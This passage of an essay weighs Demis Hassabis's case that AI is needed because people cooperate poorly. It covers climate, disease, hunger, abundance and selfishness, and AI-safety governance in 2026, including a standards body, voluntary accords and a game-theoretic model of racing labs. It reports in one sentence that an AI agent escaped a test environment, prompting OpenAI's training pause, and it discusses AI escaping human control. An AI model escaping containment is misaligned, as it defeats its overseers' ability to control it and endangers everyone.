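At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for building AI faster. He said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Like Hassabis, he argues that AI is needed because he is pessimistic about cooperation. But he concludes more specifically that concern about energy use should not hold AI back.

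The bet on AI could be reasonable even if faster AI only slightly raises the chance of major inventions. If data centres emitted 0.5 billion tonnes a year for ten years, the total of 5 billion tonnes would warm the planet by about 0.002°C. Suppose that faster AI could lead to inventions that save 100 billion tonnes, which is less than two years of the world's current emissions. Constraining AI would then increase expected emissions overall if it lowered the chance of those inventions by more than five percentage points.

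But a requirement to run data centres on clean electricity, for example, would avoid most of the 5 billion tonnes and might hardly lower that chance. Schmidt's remark also treats climate goals as something people either meet or miss, whereas 2.3°C of warming is much less harmful than 2.8°C. The more serious problem is that a world too disorganised to use the solar panels, heat pumps and grids it already has may also be too disorganised to use what AI invents. (Whether hopes of this kind weaken present efforts is a separate question.)

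### Remedies that people already have

Some of the world's largest problems already have effective remedies based on long-established science. The table gives World Health Organization (WHO) estimates for tuberculosis and measles, and United Nations estimates for hunger.

| Problem | Harm in 2024 | Existing remedy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 10.7 million people fell ill and 1.23 million died | Antibiotics, which successfully treat almost nine in ten patients with the ordinary form | Diagnosis for about 2.4 million people, and most of the $22 billion a year that countries set as a target |
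| Measles | About 11 million people caught it and 95,000 died, mostly young children | Two doses of a vaccine | Second doses for almost a quarter of children |
| Hunger | About 673 million people did not get enough food | Enough food to feed everyone | Income, peace and safe access for aid |

One person with measles can infect about 15 others if nobody is immune. To stop an outbreak, at least 14 of those 15 people, or 93%, have to be protected, and since the vaccine occasionally fails, the usual target is 95% coverage. In 2024 only 84% of children worldwide received a first dose and 76% a second. Some countries have too few clinics, or the clinics are too far away. But Canada, where the vaccine is free, lost its measles-free status in 2025 after outbreaks that spread mainly among unvaccinated people.

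Hunger has even less to do with a lack of knowledge. Farmers produce nearly 3,000 calories a day for each person on Earth, but many people can't afford enough food. In 2025 the UN-backed body that classifies food crises confirmed famine in parts of Gaza and Sudan. In both places, fighting kept food from people who needed it, and it would have kept better seeds from them too.

Fighting tuberculosis requires both more money and better tools. Countries had $5.9 billion to spend on it in 2024, about 27% of the target. Treatment usually takes months, some strains resist the main drugs, and the only vaccine is a century old and protects adults poorly. AI already helps with diagnosis. Since 2021 WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of the disease, which is especially useful where there is no radiologist.

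The lack of a solution is most of the problem for a disease like Alzheimer's, part of it for tuberculosis and very little of it for measles or hunger. Amodei acknowledged that many existing health interventions have not been applied everywhere, and he was less confident that AI could fix poverty than that it could invent things.

### When a better remedy needs less goodwill

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that a cheap, simple remedy needs much less political will than an expensive, complicated one, so an invention can succeed where years of appeals have failed. Weinberg made this argument for the IUD, and solar power is a good recent example.

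Pills that prevent HIV infection have existed since 2012, but many people struggle to take one every day. Lenacapavir, which the FDA approved for this purpose in 2025, is an injection given twice a year. In a trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it became infected. Manufacturers have agreed to sell generic versions in poorer countries for about $40 a year per person, compared with many thousands of dollars in the United States.

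In the campaign against smallpox, better technology reduced the cooperation required to an amount that rivals could manage. Freeze-dried vaccine survived in the heat, and people with little training could give it with a simple forked needle, so vaccinators could reach villages with no doctor or refrigerator. But they also had to find outbreaks, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

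Hassabis hopes that AI will also help with neglected diseases. He told a Stanford audience, in the conversation McDowell published, that drug companies neglect some diseases because they can't make money in poor countries. If Isomorphic could cut the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions, it could pay for such drugs with its profits from richer markets. AlphaFold has already helped a little by giving researchers who study these diseases protein structures they would otherwise have had to find themselves. Amodei similarly expects AI to make clean technology cheaper, which would make many objections to cutting emissions irrelevant.

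This is the best argument for the first half of premise 4, because it explains how technology can help even if people don't improve. But it applies only where cost or inconvenience is the obstacle. The money available in 2024 would cover the whole tuberculosis target only if the total cost fell by about 73%, and much of that total is spent on clinics, tests and staff, which a cheaper pill would not replace. A needle-free patch might get measles vaccine to more children, but it would not persuade parents who distrust vaccines. Cheaper food would still not reach people when an army is blocking the road.

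### Whether it has to be AGI

None of the successes described so far required AGI. AlphaFold does one kind of task, the savings the IEA describes come from existing applications, and Gilead's researchers developed lenacapavir by conventional means. Hassabis has said that specialised systems could have delivered cures while researchers built AGI more slowly.

The case for a general system is that it can speed up every step of research, while a specialised tool speeds up only one. Suppose the ten years of research in the earlier example consist of five steps of two years each. A tool like AlphaFold that makes one step almost instant saves about two years. A general system that makes every step ten times faster saves nine. Amodei has roughly this kind of system in mind when he describes AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and invents new methods, as well as analysing the results.

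Seven extra years would matter greatly to people who are already ill, but several specialised tools together might save much of that time. Neither a general system nor specialised tools would shorten the other 20 years without also improving testing, building and distribution. A general system might help with these stages too, by running factories or planning vaccination campaigns, but they are also the stages where people's decisions matter most.

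The second half of premise 4, that only AI can supply the technology in time, is hard to defend for measles or hunger, where the necessary technology already exists. It is also doubtful for emissions over the next decade, since most of the necessary cuts can come from solar panels, batteries and other equipment already on sale. It is more plausible for Alzheimer's, where decades of ordinary research have produced drugs that only modestly slow the decline. Even there, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that AI is the best hope of a cure within a few decades.

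## Whether abundance would make people less selfish

A cheaper drug or a cleaner power station can help people who are as selfish as ever. Hassabis has also suggested, more ambitiously, that technology could improve relations between people by ending the scarcity they fight over. If he is right, premise 3 matters less, because behaviour could improve after the technology arrives instead of having to improve first.

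### From free energy to the end of zero-sum competition

Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that AI would first help scientists master fusion, design much better batteries or find new superconductors, and that clean energy would then cost "basically zero". With free energy, desalination plants could turn seawater into as much fresh water as people need, and other plants could split water into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap rockets would make it possible to mine asteroids, though he expected the infrastructure to take decades. Competition for resources would then no longer be zero-sum, so one country could gain without another losing. Hassabis called scarcity a major source of both conflict and inequality, though not the only one. In February 2026 he was still talking about radical abundance, and Lichtenberg reported that he expected a "golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15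 years.

Cheap energy would help with water. Egypt takes about 55 billion cubic metres a year from the Nile and has quarrelled for years with Ethiopia over a huge dam upstream. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours, so replacing a tenth of Egypt's Nile water would take about 17 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly 8% of the electricity the country generates. If electricity cost almost nothing, Egypt would have less to fear from the dam.

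But energy is only part of the cost of water. For someone who uses 100 litres a day, desalination takes about 110 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $11 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Somebody must also pay for the plant, its filters and the pipes that carry the water to people's homes. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has one of the world's largest rivers, yet most of its people have no safe water supply at home. They lack pipes and treatment works, which would still have to be built if energy were free.

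Free energy would also directly save people less than the phrase "radical abundance" suggests. The world spends very roughly a tenth of its income on energy. Saving all of that would benefit people about as much as three or four years of ordinary economic growth. Most of the abundance would have to come from new uses for the energy and from AI doing work that people do now.

Perrigo objected that people would still get rich by mining asteroids, that land is finite, and that sharing the wealth seemed to require "a major political revolution". Hassabis admitted that he had not spent much time on the question and probably should. He accepted that many things are finite, and he limited his claim to resources. The wish for power would remain, as he had conceded, and politics would have to deal with it.

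His answer combines three claims: abundance would remove some causes of conflict, it would change how people think, and everyone would get a share of it. Any one could be true without the others. A desert country with plenty of desalinated water might stop quarrelling with its neighbour over a river, while its rulers stayed just as greedy and its poorest villages still lacked water.

The claim about conflict is the easiest to accept, as the Nile example suggests, but it applies only to some conflicts. Russia already had more land than any other country and some of the world's largest gas and oil reserves when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

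### Growth and zero-sum thinking

People can believe that a situation is zero-sum when it is not, so ending scarcity might not end the belief. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) studied where the belief comes from in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. Between 2020 and 2023, they asked about 20,400 US residents how much they agreed with four statements about ethnic groups, trade, income classes and people without American citizenship. One statement was that if one ethnic group becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of others. The researchers used the answers to give each person a score between 0 and 1, and the average was about 0.51.

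Respondents whose families had risen in relative income tended to have lower scores. For each step that respondents had climbed above their parents on a five-step scale of income relative to other families, their scores were about 0.02 lower, or 0.04 lower after the researchers adjusted for current income. Rises in earlier generations, as far back as the great-grandparents, had similar effects. These differences are small, since scores typically varied by about 0.2 from one person to another.

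Growth in the wider economy seems to matter too. Chinoy and colleagues used a World Values Survey question to compare about 91,000 people whose countries had grown at different rates during their first 20 years of life. Each extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with an answer about 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. By that estimate, the answer of someone who grew up with 5% growth would be only 0.015 lower than that of someone who grew up with 1%. If AI raised growth to 20%, the difference would be about 0.07, although the estimate is not much use for rates so far beyond ordinary experience.

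The importance of childhood would also make the change slow. If radical abundance began in 2040, the first people to spend their whole childhood in it would turn 20 in 2060. They and those born after them would not make up half of all adults until about 2090. Older people might change their minds as their own incomes rose, but Chinoy and colleagues warn that zero-sum thinking can persist after the conditions that produced it have gone. For example, Americans whose ancestors were enslaved scored higher on zero-sum thinking than others.

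Abundance could make people think in less zero-sum terms without making them less selfish. In the American survey, people who thought in more zero-sum terms were more likely to favour restricting immigration, but also more likely to favour redistribution from rich to poor and universal health care. If abundance reduced zero-sum thinking, people might welcome more immigrants but see less reason to tax the rich, which would make the abundance harder to share. These are correlations, so the effect may not occur, but they are a reason to doubt that all the good things Hassabis hopes for would arrive together.

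### Growth and tolerance

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Case for Growth* (2005) that a society usually becomes more tolerant, fairer and more democratic when living standards rise for a clear majority of its citizens. When living standards stagnate, he argued, it tends to stop improving or get worse.

*Economic Growth and the Moral Society* argues that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them. Everyone can become better off than they used to be, but they can't all be better off than their neighbours. When people feel they are doing better than before, they worry less about immigrants or minorities catching up with them.

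Friedman draws his evidence mainly from history. In the quarter-century after World War II, American incomes rose quickly and civil rights expanded. The 1880s and 1890s brought economic stagnation, anti-immigrant agitation and Jim Crow segregation laws. In Germany, the Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, before the Great Depression. Friedman accepts that the United States in the 1930s was a major exception, because incomes collapsed but democracy grew stronger. He suggests that so many people suffered at once that they felt they shared the same fate.

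A theory of this kind is hard to test, because a historian can choose where each era begins and ends. Friedman counts the discriminatory immigration laws of the 1920s as a result of stagnation, but Congress passed the harshest of them in 1924, when the economy as a whole was growing. He also predicted that if China kept growing, its citizens would "eventually" enjoy greater democracy. Chinese income per person has more than tripled since 2005, but the government has become more repressive. The prediction could still come true, but twenty years is a long time to wait if the world's problems are urgent. Wilkinson's review of Friedman's book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* praised the "spectacular range of evidence", but Wilkinson thought the theory fragile.

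Even if Friedman is right, his theory supports Hassabis less than it seems to, because it holds that the growth of living standards matters more than their level. Friedman warned that "merely being rich is no bar" to a society becoming intolerant. If living standards rose tenfold in 30 years and then stopped rising, nearly everyone would feel that they were getting ahead during those 30 years. But their grandchildren would take the abundance for granted, and could feel that they were getting ahead only by outdoing their neighbours.

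### Whether richer people are kinder

If abundance made people less selfish, one might expect rich people to be less selfish than poor people already. Well-known studies by the psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues found instead that people of higher social class tended to be less generous. One explanation was that people who need little help become less sensitive to others' feelings. But Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, noted that research outside psychology had mostly found either that the better-off were more helpful or that people in the middle were the least helpful. Two attempts to replicate one of the early psychological studies also failed.

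These studies are difficult to interpret because rich people may exaggerate their generosity in surveys, and giving away €10 is a smaller sacrifice for them. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided the first problem by testing people who did not know they were in an experiment. They deliberately misdelivered letters to 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million and the poor ones about €27,000. Each household could partly see through the envelope, which held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a card for a bank transfer that only the grandson could claim.

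The rich households returned 81% of the letters and the poor ones 38%. The gap was still large when the envelope held a transfer card, which was worthless to anyone who kept it, with rich households returning 86% and poor ones 48%. The researchers also posted 85 letters correctly in the same neighbourhoods, and only one went missing, so dishonest postal workers could not explain the result.

Money worries explained part of the difference. With each week after payday, poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return a letter, while the rate for rich households did not change. After adjusting for this and a few other factors, Andreoni and colleagues still found a gap of 31 points for the transfer cards, but they could not tell whether it came from wealth, education or something else. In an earlier version of the study, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, they had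 concluded that rich and poor did not differ in how much they cared about others after accounting for such pressures.

The payday result is probably the best evidence for Hassabis. It suggests that people under less financial pressure find it easier to do small favours, so abundance could help if it reached the poorest. It gives no reason to expect that people who are already comfortable would become kinder if they got richer. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, another lost-letter experiment, found that people returned more letters in neighbourhoods with better-educated residents in higher-status jobs, but that the neighbourhoods' economic resources made no difference. Posting a letter, which takes about three minutes, is also a much smaller sacrifice than accepting higher taxes or giving up power.

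### Goods that stay scarce

Some things cannot become plentiful for everyone, however much energy there is. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Their value to one person depends on other people having less of them. A warm house is just as warm if the neighbours have one too, but only one family can own the house with the best view in town.

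Suppose a lake has room for ten houses and a hundred families want one. The houses go to the ten families that will pay most, at a price just above what the eleventh will pay, say $300,000. If AI doubles everybody's income, the eleventh family may offer $600,000. The price would then double, and the same ten families would get the houses. Since everyone can now easily afford food and heating, the families may put even more of their money into bidding for the lake. Hirsch expected competition for positional goods, such as these houses, to become more intense as countries grew richer, for much the same reason.

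Jobs and qualifications can work in the same way. If every applicant for a job has a degree, it no longer sets anyone apart, and some will spend two more years getting another. The applicants have all studied longer, but there is still only one job. Political power is the most important case, because rival parties cannot both control the same government, and two countries cannot both rule the same city. Perrigo's point about land also applies here, since cheap desalination could make deserts habitable but could not create a second Jerusalem.

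Technology can weaken some of this competition. A fast train brings more lakes within reach of the same town. People can also compete for different things. One person may take pride in being the best chess player in the club, and another in growing the largest pumpkins. A family that loses a bidding war for a lake house is also much better off than a family that loses a fight over drinking water. Hassabis could therefore be right that ending material scarcity would make conflict less desperate, even if people kept competing just as hard for status and power.

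### Who gets a share

Whether people share the abundance depends largely on who owns its sources. Suppose a new reactor can make electricity for 1 cent a kilowatt-hour, when the next cheapest source costs 4. If many companies can build the reactor, competition should push the price down towards 1 cent, and customers will get most of the benefit. If one company controls the design, it can charge 3.9 cents, so customers save a tenth of a cent and the company keeps the other 2.9. The world already grows enough food for everyone while hundreds of millions go hungry, so making more of something does not guarantee that it reaches the people who need it.

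Hassabis called fair distribution "more of a political question" in an August 2025 interview with *The Guardian*, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*. On Harry Stebbings's podcast, he suggested that pension funds or national wealth funds might buy shares in the big AI companies so that everyone owned a piece. He also thought governments might need to redistribute the gains if only a few people received them. Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution* provides an automatic transcript of the podcast.

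Funds of this kind can work without unusual generosity. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 each in 2025. But in Equatorial Guinea, which also became rich in oil, most people stayed poor because a small ruling group kept the money. Buying shares would also favour countries that are already rich. If every country invested 5% of a year's income, a country with an income of $80,000 per person could buy $4,000 of shares for each citizen, while one with $1,000 per person could buy only $50.

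Perrigo also suggested that citizens won democracy in the West largely because they could refuse to work or threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. Hassabis replied "Maybe", and wondered whether something better might replace democracy. If rulers no longer need workers, they have less reason to share the abundance with them. Sharing would then depend more on the rulers' goodwill, or on institutions that people had built while they still had some bargaining power.

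### Keynes's forecast for 2030

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast in 1930, long enough ago to compare with what has happened since. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he looked beyond the Depression and predicted that growth would largely solve the problem of scarcity within a hundred years. He suggested that people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts, in a passage reproduced by For Work / Against Work, an online collection on the idea of work. He also expected "great changes in the code of morals", in a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2012). People would still value money for what it could buy, but they would regard the love of owning it as something close to a mental illness.

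| | Keynes's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | Four to eight times the 1930 level in advanced countries | About four and a half times in Britain and six times in the United States |
| Working week | Perhaps 15 hours | About 32 hours in Britain, including part-time workers; full-time workers did about 47 in 1930 |
| Love of money | Most people would come to despise it | No clear decline. In the late 1960s, fewer than half of new American college students called being very well off financially very important or essential; in the 2010s, more than 80% did |

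Keynes was right about income, the part of his prediction that depended mostly on technology, but much too optimistic about working hours. If British people worked 15 hours a week at today's output per hour, their average income would still be about twice what it was in 1930 (4.5 × 15/32 ≈ 2.1). Instead, they work longer and buy more. Some like their jobs, others can't pay the rent on 15 hours, and many want things that Keynes could not have imagined. Some of the extra money goes on positional goods, such as houses in desirable areas. Keynes himself distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the need to feel superior, which he thought might never be satisfied.

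The evidence on the love of money is less conclusive. The students may have wanted money for security, because college and housing had become more expensive. The kinds of people who go to college had also changed since the 1960s. Keynes, moreover, did not expect the change in morals to be complete by 2030. Still, people in rich countries have had several times their great-grandparents' income for decades, and they show little sign of having stopped caring about getting richer. Radical abundance would be a much larger change, so it might make people less selfish even though ordinary growth did not, but the past century gives little reason to expect this.

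Keynes told his readers to put up with greed for at least another hundred years because it was useful for reaching abundance. Hassabis also hopes that better relations between people will come after the technology. This order is awkward for AI because companies and governments will have to build it before abundance can make them less selfish.

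## Whether AI can be built safely without better cooperation

Premise 5 is that people can have AI safely without the better behaviour that seems out of reach. Hassabis has never claimed this, but if it is false, his conclusion is dangerous advice. The main objection turns his own pessimism against him:

1. People cooperate too badly to deal with climate change in time.
2. Making AI safe takes at least as much cooperation as dealing with climate change.
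3. So people cooperate too badly to make AI safe in time.

The first line is premise 3, applied to the problem where it is strongest. Hassabis can hardly reject it, so he has to reject the second line by showing that building AI safely takes less cooperation than dealing with climate change, or a kind that is easier to achieve. The third line doesn't imply that disaster is certain, since people could build AI recklessly and avoid disaster by luck.

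### Hassabis on climate and the race

Hassabis has come close to stating the second line of argument himself. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he told Axios that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that the world's record on climate "doesn't bode well". The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics already thought too weak because it contained no enforceable commitments. Hassabis said everybody would have to come together, "hopefully, in time", but he had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate.

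Eleven months later, Hassabis gave the same weak cooperation as a reason to want more technology. Albergotti (2026) quotes him in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* as saying that new technologies are one of the only ways to tackle climate change in "today's fragmented political world". The fragmentation that makes him worry about AI is therefore also his reason for wanting it.

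In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis described an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks if they gave themselves enough time, but he wrote that they were not doing so. Such a race is a collective action problem. The companies might all be safer if they all spent longer on testing, but one that slows down alone may just lose its place to a rival.

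### Power without better morals

The worry that people will gain power faster than the morals to use it well is much older than AI. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell set it out in *Icarus, or the Future of Science* (1924), a reply to a hopeful book about science by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. The title refers to the Greek myth in which Icarus learns to fly from his father and dies because he flies too near the sun.

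Russell argued that science helps people get what they want without making them want better things. It lets kind rulers do more good and cruel rulers do more harm. He expected the harm to be greater because he thought the strongest passions groups share are hatred and rivalry. His best hope was a world government, which he thought one dominant power, perhaps the United States, might have to impose.

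Russell also imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with something to make them benevolent. He joked that the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, or they would never bother. The companies and governments building AI have much the same problem, because they would have to become more cooperative before they would build it safely.

Russell's fears have not come true so far. Several countries have had hydrogen bombs for decades, and people have avoided a nuclear war without a world government or a dose of benevolence. But they came close to one during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so luck may be part of the reason.

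The philosophers Persson and Savulescu gave the fullest modern account of the worry in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They started by observing that it is easier to do great harm than great good. A driver can kill several people in a few seconds, but most people never get a chance to save as many. As technology improves, smaller groups become able to kill more people.

Persson and Savulescu thought that human morality had evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they feel little responsibility for harm they cause together with millions of others. Such a morality does not suit a world with nuclear weapons and a warming climate. Persson and Savulescu also doubted that moral education could improve people quickly enough, so they largely accepted premise 3.

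Their conclusion was nearly the opposite of Hassabis's. He thinks technology has to make up for people's moral limits, while Persson and Savulescu thought that people should look for ways to reduce those limits, including drugs and genetic methods if they prove safe and effective. They admitted that this research had hardly begun, and that the people who would have to develop and use such methods have the same limits as everyone else. (Using AI to improve people's morals is a more recent idea.)

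If safe AI requires kinder people, the outlook is poor, since inborn dispositions would take centuries to change. But Persson and Savulescu's argument works best for threats such as a small group with an engineered virus, because nobody may know who the members are. The companies that build the most advanced AI are well known, so good rules might be enough to control them. People tried to write some in 2026.

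### What became of the standards body

Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices brokerage firms with their funding and under government oversight. The leading labs would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Experts would test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market.

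The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. In a race, this would be its most important function, because each lab could slow down knowing its rivals were doing the same. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end" and said the heads of the other major labs broadly agreed with him.

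Within a week of the essay, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

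The three companies now plan to set up a body of their own, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would write standards for testing models, reporting accidents and certifying outside auditors, but the companies have not explained how it would enforce them. 李 adds that the companies don't expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many of the developers who release their models openly.

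Six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised strong internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anyone who accepts premise 3 should expect little from a purely moral obligation between competitors.

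The government then applied some pressure. In October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It has still given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities, but most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

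Whether 18 months is too long depends on the forecast. Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 (*DeepMind CEO*) that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, possibly 2029. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks there may be a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes his estimate and suggests that individual states may act sooner than Congress. A report commissioned by California's governor recommends giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to build better AI.

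By early December 2026, the United States had voluntary promises, a deadline for hiring auditors and some draft laws, but no body with a recognised power to coordinate a slowdown. This was still faster than climate diplomacy. Six rival companies signed a common text within three months of Hassabis's essay, whereas the Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005, 13 years after countries signed their first climate convention in 1992.

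The American government can also act alone. In June it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

International progress has been slower. All six companies that signed the White House agreement are American, and Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that the rules have to be international because nations will otherwise compete. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called in September 2026 for international oversight of the most advanced AI. Accepting oversight is much harder than calling for it. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed ten principles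 for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that urged AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, because customers get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

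The subscribers don't object to one company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But competition puts a company that does this at a disadvantage. In July, senior staff at several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The lawsuit cites the statement as a sign that the coordination had begun by then, but it could equally be a sign that the labs needed some way to coordinate.

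The suit may fail, since agreeing with an essay in public is not the same as making a deal. But it shows that bad character is not the only obstacle to cooperation. Competition law usefully stops companies from agreeing to raise prices, but here it may also discourage them from agreeing to be careful. The obvious remedy is a better rule, and Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. The subscribers don't object to companies asking for an exemption.

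In late November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. They want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

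Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, or say who would check that labs kept to it and what would happen to those that didn't. Ostrom found that long-lasting agreements usually had clear boundaries, monitors and penalties, so the proposal still lacks much of what makes such agreements last. OpenAI also does not want to end competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

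### Whether AI is easier than climate change

Defenders of premise 5 can point out that very few companies build the most advanced AI. Nearly 200 countries emit greenhouse gases, but the White House needed only six signatures. The companies also depend on chips from a few manufacturers, which makes it easier for governments to find out who could build a dangerous system. The ozone problem was similar, because fairly few companies made CFCs.

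But two countries are enough for an arms race. The number of developers may also grow as powerful methods spread. Hassabis warned Axios in July 2026 that openly released models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

Partial cooperation may also achieve less on AI than on climate change. If nine out of ten equally large emitters cut their emissions, the world gets nine-tenths of the benefit, but one careless AI developer may still cause a catastrophe even if the other nine are careful. AI development is also harder to monitor, because inspectors can see a coal plant from space but can't see a new training method.

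A better reply is that the developers share an interest in keeping control of AI. Most of the harm from one country's emissions falls on other countries and later generations, whereas an AI that escaped human control could kill its makers along with everyone else. In theory, even completely selfish people would want to avoid this.

Suppose two competing labs each value being ahead at 10, being level at 0, being behind at −20 and a catastrophe at −100. A lab that races adds *p* percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which leaves each lab worse off by *p* on average. The table shows what a selfish lab would do.

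| Risk added by each lab that races | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Race (5 instead of 0) | Race (−10 instead of −25) | Both race |
| 12 points | Hold back (0 instead of −2) | Race (−24 instead of −32) | It depends on trust |
| 25 points | Hold back (0 instead of −15) | Hold back (−45 instead of −50) | Both hold back |

At 5 points, the labs have a collective action problem, and somebody has to enforce restraint. At 25, they need no agreement. In between, each lab would hold back if it were sure the other would too, so a way to check might be enough, without fines. Climate change has no real equivalent of this middle case, because a selfish country always does better by leaving the cost to others.

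The result depends on both the actual risk and what the labs believe about it. A lab that wrongly thinks racing is fairly safe will race. Huang and Zuckerberg opposed new regulation, so fear of the risk evidently does not unite the whole industry.

The leaders of the other labs behave more or less as one would expect in the middle case, since they keep saying that they would slow down together. Some Anthropic employees have asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its rivals carry on. Amodei rejected the idea, according to a New York Times article that Hashim and colleagues quote. On the other hand, OpenAI's pause in September shows that a lab will sometimes stop by itself, at least for a while. (Outsiders can't tell whether a lab that offers to slow down means it, because the offer costs nothing until the others accept.)

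Defenders can also reply that rules are enough, even if AI companies don't become more generous. The flood-wall example supports them, because a fine worked even on neighbours who didn't care about one another. Hassabis's standards body is this kind of solution.

The reply supports premise 5 but makes premise 2 harder to defend. If people can write and enforce good rules for AI, Hassabis has to explain why they can't do the same for climate change or healthcare. If they can't write good rules for anything in time, he loses his best defence of premise 5. His argument survives only if rules can handle AI but not the problems on his 2018 list. That is possible for climate change, because there are fewer AI developers than emitters, and the developers would also suffer in an AI disaster. It is hard to believe for inequality within a country, where the government can already tax and spend.

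### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Building AI soon could be right despite a serious risk if it would end other dangers people face. This is the part of Hassabis's argument about timing, and he has been in less of a hurry than his talk of the cavalry suggests. He told Albergotti in January 2026 that it "may be a good thing" if AI does not advance as fast, and in September he supported Amodei's call to slow down.

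Let *q* be the one-time risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which people never recover. Let *r* be the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe that AI would have prevented. If people build AI now, their chance of survival is 1 − *q*. If they wait a year and this lowers the risk from AI by *d*, they have to survive both the year and the AI, so their chance is

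(1 − *r*)(1 − *q* + *d*).

This is higher than 1 − *q* whenever *d* is greater than *r*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*). Since *r* is small, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers *q* by more than about *r*(1 − *q*).

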